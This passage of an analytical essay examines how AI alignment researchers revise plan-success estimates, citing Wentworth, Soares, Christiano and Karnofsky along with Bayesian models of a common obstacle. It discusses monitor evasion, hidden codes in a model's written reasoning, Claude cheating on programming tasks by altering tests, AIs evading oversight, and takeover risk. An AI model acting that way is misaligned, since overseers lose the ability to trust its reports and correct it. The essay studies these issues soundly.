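The loss came from choosing the plan that looked best, not from anything about alignment or detail. If she also worked out the plans she had turned down, the average change over all three would be zero. The worst-looking plan, for example, has an average estimate of 21.5% and would gain 8.5 points on average. But few people spend months on a plan they have already rejected, so the rises mostly go unseen. The same thing can happen across a field. If the person who works out a plan is usually the one who liked its outline most, published accounts of detailed work will contain more falls than rises, even if researchers as a group judge outlines fairly.

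Vague plans are especially prone to this. They are harder to judge, so their estimates contain larger errors, and a plan with a larger error is more likely to look best. Suppose two of the three plans are precise, with errors of 5 points, while the third is vague, with an error of 15 points. All three still have a true chance of 30%. The vague plan will look best about 43% of the time instead of a third of the time, and when it does, its estimate will tend to be further above 30% and so have further to fall.

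Smith and Winkler's remedy is to correct the estimates before choosing, by moving each one towards the average for plans of its kind:

corrected estimate = average + w × (raw estimate − average),

where

w = variance of true chances / (variance of true chances + variance of errors).

If the true chances of such plans vary around 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the errors in the estimates also have a standard deviation of 10 points, w is one half. A plan estimated at 50% should then count as 40%. In the example of the three identical plans, the true chances don't vary, so w is zero and every estimate becomes 30%. A researcher who makes this correction with the right numbers should no longer expect to be disappointed by the plan she picks.

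The outside view, meaning the average success rate for plans of the same kind, is hard to estimate because it depends on which past plans are included. If a researcher adjusts her estimate toward an average of 30% when the true average is 10%, she will still be too optimistic. The size of her own errors is easier to learn. She can estimate the same outlines again after a few months, or ask colleagues to estimate them separately, and see how much the answers differ. This will miss any error that she repeats or that everybody shares.

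### Recording estimates before and after

A researcher can check directly whether her outline estimates drift by writing them down. Before starting the detailed work, she records the plan, its goal, its deadline and her estimate of its chance of success. When she has finished, she estimates again using the same definition of success. She keeps records of the cases where the estimate rose as carefully as those where it fell.

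Suppose she does this for 20 plans and her average confidence falls from 50% to 38%. If the individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average change is about 20 / √20 ≈ 4.5 points. The 12-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance, though the true drift could be anywhere from about 3 to 21 points. If she had seen the same average fall after only five plans, the range would include zero, and she would have no good reason to adjust anything yet.

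Subtracting 12 points from the next outline estimate would turn an estimate of 10% into −2%, so it is better to make the correction in log-odds. Going from 50% to 38% is a change of about −0.49 in log-odds, which would lower an outline estimate of 15% to about 10%.

If she picked each of the 20 plans as the best of several, part of the 12-point fall comes from that selection (the optimizer's curse). The correction would still be right for her next favourite plan, but too harsh for one that someone else assigned to her. Choosing a few of the plans at random would let her separate the effect of selection from the rest of the fall.

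A larger problem is that she can use the record only to make her outline estimates agree with her detailed ones. If the detailed ones are too low, because she gives each of ten steps a cautious 80%, the correction will make her outline estimates worse. To find out whether they are too low, she needs results, which are easiest to get for the smaller predictions within a plan, such as whether a method will work on a small model by June.

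### Wentworth's yearly reviews

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has kept a public record of roughly this kind. In *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2021), he proposed clearing up basic confusions about what agents are and how they form concepts, then building an AI that learns human values and acts on them. He gave this a "better than a 50/50 chance of working in time", with a median estimate of perhaps 10 to 15 years until AGI. Much depended on his prediction that within about five years the field would move from not knowing which questions to ask to having a shared roadmap and set of tools.

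A year later, *The Plan* (2022) explained that his 50/50 estimate had been an outside view, with an allowance for the planning fallacy and unpleasant surprises. Privately, he had expected the work to take about eight years, three for the theory and five to make it work in practice. Progress had roughly kept to that faster schedule, so he was now slightly more optimistic. But he had also hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding natural concepts in simulated environments by the middle of 2022, and that "basically didn't happen". Theory had gone faster than he expected and practice a little slower, which he called a possible warning sign.

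By the end of 2024, Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon come together, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%.

His record is unusually useful because it includes a rise as well as a fall, a missed target with a date, and a reason for each change. The reason for the later fall matters most here, because it was mainly new information. Other researchers had not converged as he predicted, and he could not have learned that by thinking harder about the plan in 2021. The fall is also well within what a coherent person could have expected, since someone at 50% confidence can assign a probability of up to 83% to being at 40% or lower at some point. So the record does not show that the original estimate was too high.

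It also has gaps that would make a correction harder. The first number was the chance that a certain plan would work in time, while the later one was the chance of a good outcome, which other people's work could also bring about. "Better than 50/50" and "below 50%" are ranges, so nobody can work out the size of the change. If he hadn't explained in 2022 that the first figure was an outside view, a reader might have compared it with somebody else's inside view and misjudged both.

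The plan kept changing too. In 2022 Wentworth stopped treating learning human values as the main early target and took corrigibility more seriously as an alternative. *The Plan* (2023) describes looking through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and then pointing the AI at it, and presents this as the middle of a range of paths to a good outcome. Wentworth had thought of his plan this way from early on. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, he says he treated the 2021 plan as the most likely path and chose his research by looking for problems that would block progress on many paths. This is a sensible way to do research under so much uncertainty, but it means that a low estimate of the written plan's chances is weak evidence about whether his work will prove worthwhile.

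*The Plan* (2025) gives no probability of success. It reports that work on Wentworth's main mathematical idea has continued but is no longer the focus, and that he and his colleague are looking for the next foothold without yet knowing what it will look like. It lists the open problems in some detail, including how to work out a system's high-level laws from its low-level parts and how a neural network represents the structure of its surroundings. One commenter complained that progress looked slow given how close Wentworth had said he was. A probability would have helped both of them, since someone who put the chance of success at 45% could list the same open problems as someone who put it at 10%.

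His most testable forecast is a smaller one from 2022, when he gave a 40% chance that the field would converge within one or two years on decoding the internal language of neural networks as its main work. If that forecast is counted as false, its Brier score is 0.4² = 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. A single forecast can't show whether he is well calibrated, and he would need several dozen like it to learn how far to adjust the next one.

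## What one failed plan says about the whole problem

Anyone judging AI safety's overall prospects from one plan like Wentworth's has to say how much that plan's failure would reveal about the others.

### From one plan to the field

To get from "this plan fails" to "AI safety is unlikely to succeed", a pessimist needs five premises:

1. The plan fails as written.
2. No repair would save it in time.
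3. Whatever defeats it also defeats the other plans people have proposed.
4. It will also defeat the plans nobody has proposed yet, or those plans will come too late.
5. Without a working plan, things go badly. People do not get lucky, and nobody stops the dangerous projects.

Working out one plan in detail can strongly support premise 1 and sometimes premise 2. It supports premise 3 only if the flaw is general. It gives very little evidence for premises 4 and 5, which depend on future researchers, governments and AI systems.

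An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum tries to reach premise 3 from a single example. The example is externalized reasoning oversight, a proposal in which developers train a language model to solve problems in written steps and check those steps for plans to deceive or hack anyone. The essay describes the training in some detail. Human raters score the reasoning, and a second model rewords it to test whether the first model's wording contained a hidden code. The developers then ask the trained system to solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge well enough that Christiano could not fault the solution.

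He thought such a system might speed up research, but he found several fatal problems. The developers would be hoping that the written reasoning was the real reasoning, that the system's goals would survive training to a superhuman level, and that a system clever enough to do the research was not clever enough to get past weaker monitors. He traced all these problems to the fact that nothing in the proposal steers training towards an aligned system. He pictured aligned systems as a few small regions in the space of possible powerful AIs, surrounded by much larger deadly regions that attract the training process. He therefore ruled out every proposal that gave no explicit reason to expect training to end in one of the small regions, including all the specific proposals for training AGI he knew of.

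The example supports premise 1 well. Premise 3 depends on the writer's picture of the regions, which nobody could establish by analysing one proposal. A proposal that gives no reason to expect success is unproven, and it is hopeless only if that picture is right. He called the essay mostly a dump of intuitions and was only 70% confident that he would still hold the important parts of his view three months later. He also did not claim premise 4, because he thought one line of theoretical work could succeed, although only a few people were pursuing it and they probably had too little time.

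### The same obstacle in many plans

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Nate Soares (2022) reviews a series of research proposals and argues that nearly all of them miss the same difficulty, which he calls the sharp left turn. This is the point when an AI system's abilities start to work in many areas it was never trained for, but its alignment does not carry over equally well. He compares this to human evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who invented birth control.

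One proposal is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that developers can ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares answers that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system aimed at any goal, even one as simple as making diamonds, and that truth is much harder to specify than diamond. Another proposal is to train a decoder alongside the AI to report what the AI knows. He expects the AI to develop concepts the decoder can't read. If the decoder keeps up, it must have become very capable itself, and developers then have to keep it honest.

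A third idea, from the researcher Vivek Hebbar, is that every correction during training makes a system both slightly more capable and slightly better aligned. Soares replies that much of a system's ability may come from sources other than these corrections, just as people get much of theirs from culture and textbooks rather than their genes. By contrast, he praises Wentworth's work on natural concepts for attacking the real problem, although he doubts it will succeed.

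This is better support for premise 3 than a single example, because Soares names the obstacle and checks several plans against it. But he warns that he is arguing with imagined versions of the researchers, and some of the researchers objected. One who worked on the truthfulness proposal said it was never a plan for solving the central problem. Another, on the decoder project, said it was not aimed at the sharp left turn. Shah agreed that the plans he favoured mostly did not address that scenario, but said this was because he thought it unlikely. A plan that ignores an obstacle fails only if the obstacle exists, and Soares can't show that it exists by finding more plans that ignore it.

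Soares also does not conclude that alignment is close to impossible. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he calls it "flatly false" that his pessimism comes from extreme technical difficulty, and he attributes a large part of it to how few people work on the problems he considers central. If he is right, premise 4 could become false as soon as enough researchers started working on those problems. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that all current techniques share an obstacle, because they rely on human supervision and people will not be able to reliably supervise superhuman models. It still calls the problem solvable, because researchers can do real experiments on it as models improve.

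### A model of a common obstacle

A simple model shows how much a run of failures should matter. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance of a common obstacle that defeats every plan. If there is no such obstacle, each plan has an independent 20% chance of working. The next plan's chance is therefore 0.5 × 20%, or 10%. After n plans have failed,

P(obstacle | n failures) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ).

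After five failures, 0.8⁵ is about 0.33, so the probability of the obstacle is about 75%. The next plan has a one in five chance of working if the obstacle is absent and no chance otherwise. Since the probability that the obstacle is absent is now 25%, the plan's overall chance of working is about 5%.

| Plans that have failed | Common obstacle | The next plan works | At least one of the next ten works |
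|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| 1 | 56% | 8.9% | 40% |
| 5 | 75% | 4.9% | 22% |
| 10 | 90% | 1.9% | 9% |

A single failure lowers the field's chance of finding a working plan among the next ten by about five percentage points. Five failures cut that chance in half. If the researcher had been certain from the start that there was no common obstacle, the next plan would still have a 20% chance of working however many others had failed, because one plan's failure would not be evidence about another.

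The result depends heavily on her starting belief. Ngo, replying to Soares, put his credence in Soares's view at perhaps 20%. Someone who started with a 20% probability of a common obstacle would raise it to 43% after five failures, and would lower the next plan's chance of success from 16% to about 11%. Someone who started at 90% would end at 96%. Of the three people, the one who started at 90% would change her estimate least, because she already expected the plans to fail.

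The model also assumes that the researcher sees only that a plan failed, not why. Knowing the reason can matter more than the number of failures. Suppose that if the obstacle exists, she would trace a failed plan to it 90% of the time, and if it doesn't exist, she would wrongly do so 30% of the time. After one failure that she traces to the obstacle, its probability is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 79%.

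One well-diagnosed failure is then stronger evidence than five unexplained ones. But if she would blame the obstacle for 90% of failures whether or not it existed, her diagnosis adds no information, and the probability is 56%, the same as after any other single failure. *Wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem* reports that the alignment plans its writer had heard fail for reasons connected to the same hard parts. This is weaker evidence if the writer would have blamed those hard parts for almost any failure.

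### Weak plans and similar plans

The result also depends on which plans people tried. In the table below, five plans have failed. The next plan is a new idea, which has the usual 20% chance of working if there is no common obstacle.

| The five failed plans | Common obstacle | The next plan works |
|---|---|---|
| Typical plans, with a 20% chance each if there is no obstacle | 75% | 4.9% |
| The weakest plans, with 5% each | 56% | 8.7% |
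| The strongest plans, with 40% each | 93% | 1.4% |
| Versions of one idea that all work or all fail together | 56% | 8.9% |

Weak plans would probably have failed even without an obstacle, so their failure is poor evidence that one exists. If five versions of one idea would all succeed or all fail together, their failures count as one.

Versions of an idea usually share some flaws but not all. Suppose that, if there is no common obstacle, the idea has a 40% chance of being sound and each version of a sound idea works half the time, so any one version has a 20% chance of working. After five versions fail, the probability of a common obstacle is 62%. A new idea then has a 7.6% chance of working, compared with about 0.4% for a sixth version of the old one. The researcher has good reason to drop the idea but much weaker reason to give up on the field.

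Real alignment plans probably have both features to some degree. Human feedback, amplification and oversight of written reasoning all depend on people or their assistants recognising bad behaviour, so they are closer to variants of one plan than to independent attempts. Researchers also tend to choose work that looks tractable, as Christiano has complained, and the most tractable plans aren't necessarily the most promising. Both points make past failures weaker evidence about future plans. They also make the number of plans people are now pursuing less reassuring, because ten similar plans give far fewer than ten independent chances of success.

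### Why a plan may fail on paper and still lead somewhere

Christiano gives the most developed reply to this kind of pessimism in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which answers Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He agrees that no current plan is particularly likely to work "without a lot of iteration and modification". But he draws a different conclusion than Yudkowsky does, because people in most fields solve technical problems by trying something, watching it fail and fixing it. He would therefore expect a first draft to fail on paper whether or not the problem can be solved.

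Yudkowsky stresses that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time a failure would be fatal. Christiano accepts this but argues that they can still learn beforehand by studying small-scale examples of misalignment, working toward standards for understanding neural networks that they cannot yet meet, and investigating open theoretical questions. He also argues that training need not involve a drastic jump from low to high intelligence, because developers could keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increased. This argument directly challenges the sharp left turn, and therefore the obstacle itself.

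Christiano also argues that a research programme can succeed if some version of it works, and future researchers get to choose the version. Showing that one version fails therefore doesn't refute the claim that the programme can succeed. A critic has to show that the objection would be hard to overcome even as people learned more, and should at least start with the strongest version available. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky readily allows that future AI systems will find some way to cause trouble, but does not give future humans the same credit for finding some way to prevent it.

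For the same reason, Christiano gives little weight to past failures at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, such as its failure to find a coherent formula for corrigibility. He thinks MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. If a small group would fail at 95% of soluble problems, one failure should raise the probability that a problem is insoluble only from 50% to 51%.

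Breaking plans can also make the next one better, as Christiano's own growing hope over a series of failed algorithms suggests. The common-obstacle model leaves this out. Suppose instead that without an obstacle the first draft has a 1% chance of working, and each failure teaches researchers enough to double the next draft's chance. After five failures, at 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, the probability of a common obstacle has risen from 50% to 58%. The sixth draft has a 32% chance if there is no obstacle, so its overall chance is

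0.42 × 0.32 ≈ 13%.

The first draft had a 0.5% chance of working. After five failures, the researcher gives the sixth draft a 13% chance, so she has a far better plan than she started with. The failures are still mildly bad news, because before any draft had failed, she would have expected the sixth to have a 16% chance.

This only works if researchers learn something from the failures. If the same flaw defeats every draft and nobody learns how to fix it, the chances do not double, and the evidence looks much more like Soares's obstacle. Christiano accepted a similar test in the discussion of Soares's essay. He told another commenter that he would probably agree if researchers had examined a range of plausible approaches, become convinced that they would fail, and only then introduced the sharp left turn as what the failures had in common, but he did not yet see it that way. He also advised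 against becoming too pessimistic about a direction before seeing fairly concretely where it gets stuck.

Christiano points out a serious weakness in his own case. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the usual pressure to fix failures may come too late. People often choose research problems that look just within reach, but nobody chose alignment for that reason, and it may not have a solution. A record of successful iteration in other fields may therefore make alignment look easier than it is. Christiano was arguing against the view that disaster is nearly certain, but he still put the risk of losing control to AI at about 20% in the discussion of his post.

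### A hopeful path with imperfect measures

Some writers have become more hopeful, or argued for more hope, by describing how things could go well. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, did so in *Success without dignity* (2023). He assumed that the AI safety field would barely grow and would make no surprising breakthroughs, but still gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover. If he is right, premise 5 is too strong, because an imperfect response could be enough.

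Karnofsky starts with AI of roughly human ability. Training might happen to give it acceptable goals, and ordinary precautions could improve the odds. For example, developers might train "watchdog" AIs to argue that other AIs are dangerous, and have people examine a random sample of these arguments in depth. If this worked, safe systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones and do a lot of research. They might find a cheap alignment method, produce a demonstration of danger that persuades governments to act, or patch so many security holes that people could contain even very capable AI. Karnofsky expects the real response to be a mess, but compares it to a mosquito net with large holes, which might still keep the person under it from getting malaria.

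Planning was the main factor here, together with a general view that nobody should be certain of an event as specific as a takeover without a very strong argument. New evidence mattered less, and came mainly from how developers trained the models of the time. He does not say that writing out the path raised his own estimate.

The main objection is that AI systems may become far more capable than their supervisors before anyone has safe human-level systems to help. Karnofsky also considers the objections that capable AI may almost inevitably develop ambitious goals and that a few misaligned systems could defeat many aligned ones. He thinks each is less than 50% likely. Together, they could still leave a great deal of risk. If each had a 40% chance of being true, all were independent and any one were fatal, the chance of avoiding all three would be 0.6³, or about 22%, which is above his 10%.

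### Partly aligned AI building better-aligned AI

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare their prediction to saying that an ice cube will melt. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) replies with two step-by-step stories in which superintelligence ends up aligned.

The more demanding story begins with an AI that people could trust with unlimited power. Developers then run something like 10,000 copies of it at ten times human speed and have them solve the rest of the problem. In the easier story, the AI only has to follow instructions on research projects that would take a human expert about 12 months. Developers ask it to build a successor that they can trust with 24-month projects. That successor then builds the next one, and so on. To check a successor more capable than itself, the AI could have many copies of itself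 work together or set problems whose answers it already has, such as old forecasting questions.

Planning and evidence both contribute to this essay's optimism. Working through the steps removes the requirement that the first system be trustworthy in every situation. The belief that developers can meet even the weaker requirement comes partly from evidence about current models. Models trained to follow instructions on English questions also follow them in programming and in other languages. The writer had also tried to push Claude off course with unusual ethical dilemmas and found that it answered much as a trustworthy person would.

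Commenters objected that the first step assumes the problem is already solved. One pointed out that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. People can check automatically whether a model has altered the tests for its code, but it is much harder to check whether a change to a future AI will make it more obedient or just better at avoiding oversight. The writer answered that people only have to align the first system, which need not be much smarter than they are. Each later system would then oversee a successor only slightly more capable than itself.

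That answer makes each step smaller but adds more steps. Ten doublings would take the AI from one-year projects to projects of about a thousand years. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving alignment given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%. At 99%, it is about 90%. The success rate could rise if aligned systems get better at alignment, or fall if small errors build up. The essay gives no rate, and concludes only that the book's arguments are compatible with a risk from 10% to 90%.

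A commenter objected to treating such a wide range as the natural response to uncertainty. The last digit of 139! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 139) must be 0, because one of the numbers multiplied is 10, but someone who missed this might give each digit a 10% chance. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky has found an argument about AI that is almost as decisive. Such an argument would justify great confidence, but the example does not show that Yudkowsky has one.

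### A lower estimate after new evidence

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) describes how its writer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell over about five years, mainly because of new evidence about the properties of large language models and progress in aligning them. Some earlier worries concerned kinds of AI that developers did not end up building, and the writer argues that they don't apply to language models.

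The essay also tries to measure how much of the problem remains. It starts from a scale of difficulty by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which runs from trivial through steam engines, the Apollo programme and the mathematical problem P versus NP to impossible. The writer used AI models to estimate how many years of full-time work by one person each had taken:

| Problem | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
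| Steam engine safety, about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry through the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, still unsolved | 3,000–6,000 so far |
| AI safety and alignment | 3,600–27,000 so far |

The writer guesses that alignment is 10–20% done. Taking the middle estimate of 10,000 person-years so far, the whole job would need 50,000 to 100,000, which is more than steam engine safety needed but far less than Apollo. The inputs are rough. When the writer asked two AI models to research the amount of alignment work so far, one of ChatGPT's ranges (12,000 to 26,000 person-years) did not overlap with one of Claude's (5,300 to 8,700).

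The most important objection is that alignment may need a new way of thinking rather than more of the current work. If so, much of the effort so far may not help with superintelligence, and the 10–20% is meaningless. This is the common obstacle again, which would defeat all the existing approaches together, so progress on them would reveal little about how much work remained. The writer finds this view somewhat implausible, because safety in most industries comes from many layers of precautions and patient repairs. But the writer accepts that some vital piece of theory could be missing, much as engineers could not have made aircraft safe without understanding aerodynamics. Such a gap is most likely in controlling systems much smarter than people, in the writer's view.

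Even without a gap of that kind, the writer doesn't expect researchers to finish before superintelligence arrives, despite having become more hopeful about how hard the problem is. The essay therefore recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time.
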